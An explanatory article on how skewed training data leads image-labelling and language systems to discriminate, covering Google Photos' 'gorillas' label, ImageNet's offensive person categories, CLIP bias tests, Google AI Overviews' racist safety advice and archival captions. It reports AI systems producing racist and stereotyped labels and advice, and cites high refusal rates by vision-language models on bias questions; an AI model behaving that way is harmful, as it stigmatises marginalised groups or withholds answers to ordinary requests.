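# How historically skewed training data leads AI systems to discriminate against marginalised groups

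## What skewed training data and discrimination are

In mid-2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, which sorts users' pictures by content, had labelled photographs of Alciné and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry" (AFP, *Google apologises after photo app tags black couple as 'gorillas'*, 2015) and stopped the app from using the label. The app still didn't use it eight years later, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas* (2023).

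The app performed automated labelling, in which a trained model attaches words or categories to images or records. The model learns from training data, a large collection of examples. This data is skewed when it over-represents some groups, leaves others out or misdescribes them, which can happen because people made the examples at a particular time and place, for a particular purpose. The worst affected are often marginalised groups, meaning people with less power or standing in a society because of their origin, gender, appearance or another social identity. These groups seldom had much say in what was recorded about them.

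### How a model learns from examples

An image-labelling model starts as many adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds it a picture, compares its output with the label (the word or value that somebody attached to that picture), and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this for every picture in the training collection, usually many times. Formally, it searches for a function f that minimises the average of J(f(x), y), where x is the picture, y its label, and J a penalty for getting the label wrong.

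A model can have high average accuracy and still fail a small group. If 5% of the pictures show members of one group, a model that fails on all of them and succeeds on the rest is 95% accurate, and improving on that 5% can raise its accuracy by at most five points. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives a medical example: pregnant people may make up only 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, so even a perfectly representative sample leaves the model less reliable for them.

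The label y is whatever somebody wrote down. If cataloguers wrote "housewife" under every picture of a woman in a kitchen, then "housewife" counts as the correct answer in training.

Language models need no labels of this kind. During training, the model predicts the next word of a text, which is hidden from it, and the text supplies the answer. The model also learns embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. If most of the text refers to engineers as "he", then "he" is the better guess after "the engineer said that", and training makes the model more likely to predict it. Chatbot developers then add post-training, a later stage that uses further examples, also chosen by people, to teach the model to follow instructions and avoid unwanted answers.

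### Where a skew gets in

A city archive might want to train a labelling model on its old press photographs. The collection contains what newspapers kept and very few family albums. It shows the people editors thought worth photographing, and some districts may appear only in crime coverage. Cataloguers chose each person's subject heading from a fixed list, without that person's input, and used the nearest heading when none fit. Someone must also decide what the model should predict. If the target is the old heading, a model that repeats it will get a perfect score, even where the heading fits the person poorly.

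Suresh and Guttag sort troubles like these by the stage at which they arise. Three of their seven sources of harm concern the making of the data:

- Historical bias arises even when people have sampled and measured everything perfectly, because the world that the data describes was unequal. Example: embeddings learned from large bodies of text tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men.
- Representation bias arises when the sample has too little of some part of the population for the model to work well there. Example: records of an infectious disease may cover only the patients whom someone thought ill enough to screen.
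- Measurement bias arises when the recorded quantity is a poor proxy, or stand-in, for the thing of interest, or a worse one for some groups than for others. Example: arrests stand in for crime, although police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely.

The scheme can also be written mathematically. Let X be what one wants to know about people and Y what one wants to predict. A sampling function s draws some people from the population, the functions r and t turn X and Y into the recorded columns X′ and Y′, and training finds a function f from X′ to Y′. Historical bias is present in X and Y themselves. Representation bias comes from s, or from the choice of population that s draws from, and measurement bias comes from r and t. Collecting more examples changes only s, so it may help a group that is missing from the data, but the new examples are still recorded through the same faulty r and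 t.

Historical bias is the difficult category in the scheme because identifying it takes a value judgement. An earlier draft, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), uses image search as its example. In 2018, women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives. A search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would be accurate but might still do harm, and Google changed its results to show more women. Suresh and Guttag leave the decision about which results to show to the people with a stake in it, including those whom the results affect.

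*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a case where a variable that matters for the task depends on a sensitive characteristic "but in principle it should not". Applying this definition requires a judgement about what should be the case. Somebody who assumes that groups have equal potential but that society treats them unequally will see bias in a gap in school grades, while somebody who takes the grades at face value will see a legitimate difference. Inspecting the grades cannot settle which of them is right.

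### Period, region, political system and culture

The circumstances in which people make records leave different kinds of trace, and the differences matter for repair.

Suresh and Guttag cite work by Garg and colleagues, who found that embeddings trained on text from one decade reflect that decade's biases about women and ethnic minorities. Adding more text from the same decade would not remove those biases.

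Regional skew is mostly a shortage of examples from some places. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it did markedly worse with some subjects, including "bridegroom", when the picture came from Pakistan or India. For this kind of skew, adding pictures from underrepresented places is at least the right sort of remedy.

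Political systems can shape the categories used in data. South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 required officials to assign every inhabitant to a racial class. A model trained on records from that register would process apartheid's racial classes like any other recorded fact about a person.

The same sign can mean different things in different cultures. Suresh and Guttag also describe work by Patton and colleagues, who studied Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago and hired people from the community to interpret them. Some phrases that would suggest aggression elsewhere turned out to be lyrics by a local rapper. A general-purpose model would probably have misclassified them, and outside annotators might well have done the same.

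### Harm by allocation and harm by representation

Researchers commonly divide the resulting harms into two kinds. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan or a place in a care programme. Representational harm occurs when a system stigmatises people, stereotypes them or leaves them out. The "gorillas" label is a representational harm because it echoes centuries of racist abuse, even though Alciné did not lose a job or loan as a result.

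In tests by BBC Wales, several AI tools literally erased visible differences from pictures. In Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026), Rhiannon Morgan describes a workplace photograph in which AI editing had smoothed away the signs of her rare skin condition.

One system can cause both allocative and representational harm. Suresh and Guttag's draft mentions a search engine that showed advertisements about criminal records disproportionately to people who searched for African American names. Such an advertisement spreads a stereotype to the people who searched, and it also causes allocative harm if a lender sees it and turns the applicant down. Allocative harm gets more attention. Suresh and Guttag think this is because it is easier to measure and more people recognise it as harm.

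### What the law means by discrimination

The law defines discrimination more narrowly than everyday usage does. European Union law, in the Racial Equality Directive of 2000 and related directives, distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating a person less favourably than someone in a comparable situation because of a protected trait, such as ethnic origin or sex. Indirect discrimination is applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of reaching it. United States law makes a roughly similar distinction between "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact".

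Most cases that involve a trained model seem to be indirect discrimination, since few developers include ethnicity as an input. Élise Degrave, a professor of digital law at the University of Namur, points out in The Brussels Times' *Is AI racist?* (2026) that postcodes and names can still act as proxies for ethnic origin or social background. Her example is an administration that tells an algorithm to look for fraud first in a poor neighbourhood, which exposes the residents to more inspections than people in wealthier areas. When a proxy is very closely tied to a protected characteristic, using it can count as direct discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice, for example, treats refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination.

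A statistical difference is therefore not unlawful by itself. A fire service's fitness test that fails more women than men is lawful if the job requires that level of fitness and no test that excluded fewer women would be adequate. Similarly, if a model refuses more loans to one ethnic group, a court will ask which criterion produced the gap, what purpose it serves, and whether the lender could have managed without it. A large gap may still shift the burden of proof to the lender. Equal overall approval rates prove little, since a lender can still reject an individual applicant for having a foreign-sounding name.

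Nadine Brauns of Unia, Belgium's equality body, told The Brussels Times that automated systems make it harder to identify the criteria behind a decision. Unia opened 757 files on racial discrimination of all kinds in 2025, but has so far received relatively few complaints explicitly about algorithms. This may mean the problem is small, or equally that people do not know a model was used to reject them.

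### When the data is to blame

Suresh and Guttag warn that "not all problems should be blamed on the data," and their other four sources of harm arise later. Aggregation bias occurs when a single model serves groups that needed different ones. Learning bias can occur when developers shrink a model to save computing power, and the smaller model keeps frequent patterns at the expense of rare ones. Evaluation bias occurs when a test set contains too few members of a group to reveal that the model fails them. Deployment bias occurs when people use a sound model for a purpose it was not built for, as when courts use a score for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence. Post-training and a poor choice of target can also add bias.

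In August 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results, were giving alarming advice to people who mentioned the origin of the person they were with. When Tangermann and Christian typed "I'm alone with an African" for *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (2026), they were advised to lock the door and to call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Euronews, 2026) reports that complaints about similar answers spread through the French media.

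In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026), who researches search engines, replaced "muslim" with "Christian" and "hindu" and did not get the harmful answer that "muslim" had produced. But other users reported such answers for other religions and identities. Mitra thinks the results almost certainly vary with place, time and user, and that Google may also be drawing its answers partly at random.

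Swapping the name of one group for another in a query can show that the name changed the answer, but not why. The association may come from the model's training text, from the web pages that the search engine fetched, or from post-training that taught the model to treat "I'm alone with" as a call for help. Imperatrice (2026), in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, tried the query on several models, naming people of several origins. This narrows down the cause only as far as we know how the models differ, and companies disclose little about their training data.

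An investigator with access to the training data can trace an output to its source by finding the offending word in the list of labels or the phrase in the text. This evidence is persuasive when the output is unusual enough to have only one likely source. It is weak for a common stereotype, because thousands of documents will contain it and finding it in one proves little.

The strongest test of whether training data causes a model's bias is to change the data, retrain, and keep everything else the same. Suresh and Guttag give two invented cases. In the first, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains, and the model improves, so the shortage of examples was at fault. In the second, her colleague's model rates job applicants from their CVs and seldom rates women as suitable. He adds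 many more women and retrains, but nothing changes, because the labels were biased ratings that people had given, and every added CV came with another such rating. His data was still at fault, but he needed to change the labels to test that. If retraining doesn't help, it rules out only the part of the data that was changed.

Where retraining is too expensive, researchers can compare existing models that learned from different data. For example, Garg and colleagues trained embeddings on text from separate decades. This comparison is less clean than a controlled change to the data, because text from different decades also differs in vocabulary and in the kinds of publication that survive.

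By these standards the evidence on Google Photos is decent but not conclusive. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that Alciné asked what sample images the company had used. Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology later told The New York Times that the training collection had too few photographs of Black people. They also said that Google had not asked enough employees to try the feature before its release, which explains why nobody caught the fault but not how it arose. Their account is plausible and they were in a position to know, but it is testimony, not an experiment. Google says that it has since diversified its image collections, but because the label was switched off, users could not see whether that fixed the fault.

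## How image-labelling systems learned offensive and stereotyped labels

Nobody outside Google could inspect the images used to train Google Photos, but ImageNet is public, and researchers have traced its labels to their source. The full collection, which a research team built in 2009, holds 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts. Most published work uses a subset of 1,000 concepts from a yearly competition.

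ImageNet's labels come from a fixed list taken from a dictionary. Newer models learn instead from the captions of pictures on the web, and users type in the labels for the model to choose from. Both kinds of system have produced offensive labels, but in different ways.

### From dictionary to training labels

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how ImageNet was created and what went wrong. Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to build ImageNet.

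ImageNet's list of concepts came from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton started compiling in 1985. WordNet groups nouns into synsets, sets of synonyms that each stand for one concept, and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy (a coffee table is a kind of table). A dictionary has good reason to include slurs, because people use them and readers look them up, but that reason doesn't apply to the labels a model is taught as correct answers. In 2009 the ImageNet team deleted every synset whose definition included a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but insults without such a warning remained.

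Next, a program sent each synset to several image search engines in several languages. Search engines at that time could hardly analyse pictures, so they matched words in captions and tags, and only about 10% of the results were right.

More than 50,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then filtered over 160 million candidate images. Each worker saw a concept, its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on every picture that showed the concept. The team included a picture if enough workers agreed. Nobody asked the workers whether the word was an insult, or whether a photograph could show the concept at all. People also tend to say "yes" when asked whether a picture contains a given thing. The team required more agreement for difficult concepts, but there were so many candidates that some pictures usually got through.

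The category "Bahamian" shows how this can produce a stereotype even when no worker is prejudiced. A photograph seldom reveals a person's nationality. The search engines returned the most distinctive pictures for the word, which showed people in traditional costume, and those were also the pictures that workers could agree on. So the category filled with pictures of people in a costume that Bahamians wear only on special occasions. A model trained on these pictures will learn to recognise the costume and will probably fail to recognise a Bahamian in office clothes.

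Milder versions of this turn up even in sensible categories. "Mother" contains mostly women holding children, and "beekeeper" mostly people with bees.

High accuracy does not justify such a label. Yang and colleagues trained a standard network on 143 of the person categories. It was correct 63.8% of the time on categories that people find easy to picture and 53.0% on the rest. But it got 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. Many of the pictures in that category showed old artefacts, which are easy to tell apart from photographs of people.

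### What the audit found

ImageNet had 2,832 categories of people, which contained about 8% of its images. Twelve graduate students sorted these categories into offensive, sensitive and safe, with instructions to err on the side of caution. They judged 1,593 of them offensive or sensitive. Those categories held 600,040 images, slightly more than half of all the images filed under people.

Not all of the 1,593 "unsafe" categories in ImageNet were slurs. They also included words such as "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist", which are harmless in a dictionary but may offend when a machine applies them to a stranger's face. In an announcement summarising the project, Yang and colleagues reported that 2,394 categories were safe or sensitive, which leaves about 440 that the students considered offensive in any context. Twelve other people would have drawn the lines somewhat differently, but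 440 is still a lot of offensive labels in a dataset used as a source of correct answers.

Yang and colleagues tested whether a picture can show each of the remaining 1,239 categories. They asked crowd workers to rate how easily each word brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). "Hobbyist" averaged 1.20 and "rock star" 4.86. Only 158 categories reached 4, the threshold they recommend for training. The ratings are a rough measure of what a picture can show. "Daughter" got a perfect 5.0, perhaps because some workers thought of their own daughters, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman.

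Of those 158 categories, 139 had at least 100 images, and crowd workers recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the people in a sample from each. Women were underrepresented overall. On average, 6.2% of the pictures showed someone with dark skin, compared with 66.4% for "rapper" and 34.5% for "basketball player". The figure for "first lady" was 51.9%, because Michelle Obama was First Lady when the team collected the pictures. So a system can learn a stereotype from a category's pictures even when the category has an inoffensive name and a visible meaning.

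### ImageNet Roulette and the withdrawals

Few models learned the insulting labels, because most models trained on ImageNet used the competition subset, which contains only three categories of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player).

The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen wanted to see what would happen if a model learned the labels in ImageNet's person categories. Their September 2019 essay, *Excavating AI*, presents ImageNet Roulette, a web application built on a model they had trained only on those categories. When a user uploaded a photograph, the program looked for a face and returned the picture with a box around the face and one of the labels.

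This is very clear evidence of where the labels came from, because the model could only output words from the list. It is weaker evidence of harm in ordinary use, because Crawford and Paglen deliberately chose the most troubling part of the data and did not measure how often the application gave people insulting labels or whether it did so more often for some groups than others.

Crawford and Paglen also looked through ImageNet's training pictures and found a child in sunglasses under "failure", a young man with a beer under "alcoholic", and a pregnant woman asleep on an aeroplane under "snob". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, although a person's appearance doesn't show their academic rank. The hierarchy placed a term for intersex people under "sensualist". Crawford and Paglen compare this with the Library of Congress, which filed books on gay and lesbian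 themes under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes" until campaigners got the heading changed in 1972. The comparison seems fair, because in both cases cataloguers recorded a judgement about a group, and the heading stayed in use long after many people had rejected it. One difference is that librarians could see the heading and complain, while most of the people in ImageNet didn't know they were in it.

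ImageNet's makers had already begun their review in September 2018, so Roulette did not prompt it. In January 2019 they switched off downloads of everything except the competition subset. By then the full list had been public for about ten years.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built another dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images, by entering WordNet's nouns into search engines and saving the results at 32 by 32 pixels. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that its labels included slurs. Its creators withdrew it permanently, explaining that the images were too small and too numerous to check by hand. Crowd workers had never confirmed the labels, so the slurs must have come from WordNet. This supports the view that ImageNet's offensive labels came from there too.

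In March 2021, ImageNet (2021) announced the removal of 2,702 of its person categories, leaving about 130. This went further than the 2019 plan, which was to delete the unsafe categories and only flag those that were hard to picture. ImageNet's makers also released a version of the competition subset with blurred faces and found that models trained on it lost very little accuracy.

Neither withdrawal affects the copies that people had already downloaded. Crawford and Paglen point out that once a collection disappears, outsiders can no longer trace a fault in a system in use back to it.

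### How CLIP assigns labels

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of labels. It consists of two networks, one that turns images into embeddings and one that does the same for text. Training adjusts both networks on batches of captioned pictures, so that each picture's embedding moves closer to that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

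To label a picture, a user types in some candidate labels. Let u be the embedding of the picture and v₁, v₂ and so on those of the candidates. The program computes the similarity cos(u, vₖ), the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, for each candidate k. It then turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(s · cos(u, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(u, vⱼ))

Here s is a scaling factor fixed during training, and the sum runs over all the candidates. The candidate with the largest share becomes the label.

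The system divides probability among only the labels that the user typed. "Thief" can therefore receive the largest share without fitting the picture well, as long as the other labels fit it even less. "None of these" receives a share only if somebody adds it as a label.

### The 2021 tests

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, tested the model on 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection of faces sorted by age, gender and seven categories of race. The candidate labels included 14 that combined a race with a gender, four that were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three about crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). Because all the portraits showed people and none showed a crime, any non-human label was wrong and any crime label was baseless.

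CLIP gave 4.9% of the portraits a non-human label. The rate was 14.4% for Black faces and below 8% for every other racial group. CLIP gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. Among people aged 20 or under, about 14% got a non-human label and about 18% got a crime-related one.

Agarwal and colleagues then ran the test again with one more candidate label, "child". Among people aged 10 to 19, the proportion given either a crime label or a non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. For people in their sixties, it barely changed (16.2% to 15.5%). The model and the portraits were the same in both runs, so about half of these errors in the younger group depended on the absence of a "child" label. Without it, a photograph of a boy probably matched "man" so poorly that a crime or non-human label could score higher.

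Leaving a label off the candidate list is a mistake in how someone uses the model, and any user can make it. It doesn't so easily explain the racial gap, because the same list applied to everyone. Some of that gap must come from the embeddings that CLIP learned.

The FairFace categories also limit these results. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, acknowledges that FairFace has no category for some large groups, so the results don't show how CLIP treated them.

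### What the captions contained

OpenAI did not release the pictures and captions it used to train CLIP. The nearest public equivalent is LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web, which other developers have used to train their own versions of CLIP. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) set out to measure who appears in these pictures and which words accompany them.

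The dataset was too large for any team to label by hand, so Girrbach and colleagues used a program to find the people in each picture. They then used three existing models to describe a sample of these people and kept the cases where all three agreed (with a looser rule for pictures of mixed gender). They trained classifiers on these cases and used them to assign a perceived gender and race to nearly 200 million human figures. Two human annotators checked 648 images. On race, the classifier agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other (0.638 against 0.654 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but people do not agree very well about race from photographs.

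They then selected every caption that contained any of 63 words related to crime. Men appeared in the matching pictures 57% more often than expected from their share of the whole collection. The table shows the researchers' figures for race alongside results from the CLIP tests by Agarwal and colleagues.

| Perceived group | Non-human label from CLIP, 2021 | Crime label from CLIP, 2021 | Appearance with crime words in LAION-400M, relative to the group's share |
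|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% | +51% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% | −22% |
| Indian or South Asian | 7.6% | 24.4% | +13% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% | +19% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% | +206% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% | +20% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% | −22% |

The counts by Girrbach and colleagues match the earlier findings for gender but poorly for race, although they say the counts confirm those findings. CLIP gave crime labels most often to White faces, yet White people appear with crime words less often than expected in the captions they counted. OpenAI's training captions may have differed from these, or the list of candidate labels may have affected some groups more than others. Either way, the 2021 figures do not fit the popular account that CLIP learned from web captions to label Black people as criminals. CLIP did give non-human labels mainly to Black faces,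 but a count of crime words cannot explain those labels.

Girrbach and colleagues have much better evidence for gender. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor", they calculated the proportion of women in the captioned pictures that showed only women or only men. They then measured how much closer the word lay to pictures of women than to pictures of men in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. In a linear fit, the proportion of women accounted for between 57% and 71% of the variation in this measure, depending on the test pictures. Two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion gave similar results.

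This is a correlation, since nobody changed the captions and retrained the models. But it covers thousands of words and a dozen CLIP models, and it is hard to think of another cause that would reproduce the pattern word by word. The same analysis for race was inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White.

### Google Photos and its blocked label

The CLIP figures make the 2015 "gorillas" error look less like a freak accident, because a model from another company, six years later, also mislabelled Black people as apes more often than it did anyone else.

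Google's first explanation was that the app had also labelled people of all races as dogs, according to Yonatan Zunger, then the company's chief social architect, quoted in ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that an iPhone 8 filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal", but also that a white colleague's children had received the same label. Without error rates for each group, these anecdotes can't show how unequal the errors were.

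The New York Times tested the block in May 2023 with a collection of 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Lemurs were the only primates it could find. Apple's photo app gave similar results. Google Lens, a tool that searches the web by picture, did not name a gorilla but retrieved photographs of other gorillas, so its model could evidently recognise the animal.

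A Google spokesman said that the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and later left the company, agreed with removing it, at least for a while, since few people need to search for gorillas. Removing the label is reasonable for a photo album, but it does not prevent similar errors in other products. Years later, during internal tests, a Google home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals, according to a person who worked there at the time. Google fixed the fault before release.

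The latest published test seems to be the one from May 2023, so it is unclear whether searching for "gorilla" works today. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated exhibit page, says that the block was still there "nearly a decade later", but it describes no test. The app still blocks some words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 2026) reported a user's complaint that searches for "cannabis" found nothing in their own photographs, while "hemp" brought up the pictures they wanted.

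### Politicians and their hair

Labels can be accurate individually and still add up to a stereotype. Carsten Schwemmer and colleagues showed this in 2020 by submitting photographs of members of the United States Congress to commercial labelling services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Pictures of women received about three times as many labels for physical appearance as pictures of men. Many of these labels were correct, but the services applied them less often to men with the same features, such as brown hair.

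Checking only whether each label is true would miss this kind of bias. Members of Congress make a good test group because they all do the same job and pose for similar portraits, so lower-status jobs can't explain the labels given to the women.

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test with CLIP and found similar results. Using the labels that the three services had returned, CLIP attached "blonde" and "brown hair" more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. The only four occupations it attached more often to women were "judge" and three terms for television news presenters.

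They also varied the threshold, the minimum share a label needs before the program reports it. With a list of 300 occupations and a threshold of 4%, the top labels for both sexes were words such as "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The model contained these associations at either threshold, so whoever set the threshold decided whether users would see them.

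### Tests of newer models

Many recent vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures, decline to label people. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions from four older tests in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*. A typical question is whether the person in a picture is a CEO or a secretary. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused to answer between 49% and 97% of the time, depending on the test, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100% of the time.

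The old tests are almost useless when models refuse to answer, because there are no answers to compare. So Hirota and colleagues gave 20 models a portrait from the FairFace dataset as if it were the user's own photograph, and asked for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. None of the models refused in a check of 300 prompts.

The portraits still affected the stories. Characters were more often mechanics when the user appeared to be a man, and more often nurses when the user appeared to be a woman. Health workers appeared more often for Black users, and lawyers more often for White users. On a scale from 0 (the user's group made no difference) to 100 (the maximum), gender bias in the stories ranged from about 14 for GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 48 for one of the open models. Some of each score may be due to chance, since a rare occupation will seldom split evenly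 between groups, so the differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves. Developers have since released newer models than any of these 20, so the scores may not apply to the models people use now.

*VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) audited six models and found that they refused queries about demographic groups at rates from 0 to 65%, depending on the group.

Researchers still apply CLIP to faces. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) tested it on smartphone photographs, with only words for the two genders as candidate labels. Given the whole face, one version correctly labelled about 94% of women and 98% of men. Given only the area around the eyes, it correctly labelled 99% of men but only 55% of women, and labelled the other women as male. Moving the decision threshold between the two labels brought the rates much closer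 together, to 83% for men and 88% for women, so much of this bias came from where the threshold had been set.

A simple account based on skewed data does not easily explain recent results from SteerViT, a model that points to the part of a picture that matches a phrase. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) gave it grids of four people, some of them artificial portraits identical except for race or gender, along with phrases that matched nobody in particular. On those portraits, the model selected the Black person 12.8 percentage points more often for "the monkey" than for "the dog", and 9.2 points more often for crime words than for the names of occupations. When asked to find "the man" among four women of different races, it selected the Black woman 75.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The effects for crime and animal words were much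 smaller on ordinary photographs, between two and three points.

Yet the words "criminal" and "thief" never occur in the captions SteerViT was trained on, so Azizi and colleagues looked elsewhere for the source of the association. SteerViT joins a finished image model to a finished text model with a small set of trained layers. On its own, the image model did not favour the Black woman, and the text model did not place crime words any closer to "Black" than it placed occupations. The association appeared only when the added layers combined the two models. When the researchers gave the crime phrase to only the last two added layers and "the person" to the rest, 93% of the crime effect remained.

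So a model can produce a racist association that is absent from the captions it learned from. Training data may still be partly responsible, because both finished models had learned from huge collections of their own, which might contain a weak association. But deleting offensive captions from SteerViT's training set would have achieved nothing, because it had none with those two words. The fault is not inevitable in models of this type, since four others that locate things from a phrase showed no such effect for crime words.

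### The dispute over classifying people by appearance

Crawford and Paglen argue that deleting slurs from a list of labels or balancing the skin tones in the photographs leaves the underlying fault in place. In their view, a photograph has no inherent meaning, and whoever attaches a word to a person in it exercises power over that person. They see systems that infer character or identity from a face as a return of physiognomy, the discredited belief that facial features reveal what someone is like.

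Crawford and Paglen's best example is Diversity in Faces, a collection of almost a million photographs that IBM assembled after critics showed that its software often failed on people with darker skin. To make sure the collection was varied enough, IBM measured facial symmetry and skull shape, though nineteenth-century race scientists had also measured skulls. Crawford and Paglen add that a more balanced collection mostly makes surveillance work better on more people.

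Yang and colleagues concede that calling a category "safe" does not make it "possible, useful, or ethical" to read that label from a picture. They wonder whether "basketball player" should be replaced with "person interacting with a basketball". But they think some labelling of people is worthwhile, such as spotting swimmers for safety. For the categories that remain, they propose a tool that removes pictures of overrepresented groups until the proportions match a target the user chooses, such as equal numbers or the proportions in a census.

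The critics have largely won the argument over labels for traits that a camera cannot record, such as nationality, religion or debt. The makers' own audit left 158 categories out of 2,832, and ImageNet later deleted nearly all the rest. The critics' case is weaker for visible activities. "Trumpeter" mostly means a person with a trumpet, and a wrong label does that person little harm. The critics are right that the choice of pictures skews even harmless categories, as the figures for "rapper" show, but that is a reason to balance the pictures rather than drop the category.

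Gender and race are harder, because the people who measure bias need those labels too. Nearly every figure in this section depends on a person or program having judged from a photograph that someone was Black or a woman. Yang and colleagues collected such labels but decided not to publish them for individual images, since a wrong one could distress the person pictured. As a result, outsiders cannot use them to calculate a model's error rate for each group. Girrbach and colleagues release theirs only on request, and recommend that future collections let people describe themselves. That would answer most of the objections, but it isn't possible for hundreds of millions of pictures taken from the web without asking anyone. Until better collections exist, a complete ban on classifying people by appearance would also end most audits. It seems more sensible to allow such labels for counting a system's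 errors but forbid using them to describe a particular person.

Filtering can also remove less in newer systems, because users can supply their own labels. ImageNet's makers could delete a category, but anyone can type "criminal" into a model like CLIP. Image generators can even produce pictures of the stereotype. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two well-known models to change photographs of faces to reflect another race, or a gay or straight orientation, and the models often did so.

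The remaining option is to teach a model when not to answer. Azizi and colleagues retrained SteerViT's added layers so that it could decline to point at anyone. The retrained model still pointed to people by their visible jobs. It refused 99.8% of the sensitive descriptions from its training, but only 62% of new ones. The 2009 filter on WordNet had a similar gap, since it caught only words that someone had already marked as offensive.

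## Automated labelling of historical photographs and museum records

Archives and museums hold far more pictures than their staff can describe. Britain's National Archives has millions of photographs, but its online image library lets people search only about 75,000 of them by keyword. Many institutions therefore want models to tag, date or caption their old material. This combines two kinds of skew. The existing record may reflect the views of a colonial officer, a wartime censor or a long-dead curator, and the model usually learned from much more recent pictures.

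*AI, Cultural Heritage and Bias* (2024) points out that the collections were skewed before anyone captioned them, because somebody chose what to keep and colonisers bought or seized many of the objects. It also warns that small institutions may buy ready-made software never trained on material like theirs.

### One soldier, two captions

A photograph dated 23 October 1917 shows three soldiers in a muddy field in northern France, one of them apparently wounded. Two French archives hold copies. Under the copy at La Contemporaine, someone wrote "Blessé français évacué sur l'arrière" (French wounded evacuated to the rear). The other archive, the French military's image archive, describes the wounded man as a "tirailleur sénégalais", a Senegalese rifleman.

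The example comes from *(Mis)Matching Metadata* (2023), an article about the Franco-British project EyCon. The project collects photographs of wars from 1890 to 1918, particularly wars outside Europe, and tests AI tools on them.

Neither caption is plainly false. The man fought for France, and the army called its infantry from all over French West Africa "tirailleurs sénégalais", so he may not have come from Senegal. But the first caption doesn't indicate that he was a colonial soldier. Katherine Aske and Lise Jaillant, who worked on EyCon, warn in PetaPixel's *Righting the Record on Photos of Wartime Europe* (2022) that colonial troops can be left out of European history this way.

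Digitisation preserves the difference. Archives mostly copy the notes on the original into the metadata (the descriptive information attached to a digital record). Here, each caption automatically became a title. A search for "sénégalais" will find the military archive's copy but miss the other one unless another part of its record mentions where the man came from.

If an archive ran a tagging model on the picture, the tags "soldier" and "helmet" would be correct but wouldn't help a historian of West African troops. Someone would have to choose a more precise term for the man, and the standard lists of terms also reflect a point of view. EyCon's list is based on Iconclass, a classification of subjects in art, which the project's own researchers consider predominantly Eurocentric. France's national library files the events in China of 1899–1901 under "Boxeurs, Guerre des" (Boxer War), where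 another list might use "rebellion". EyCon could invent better terms, but then its records would no longer match those of other archives.

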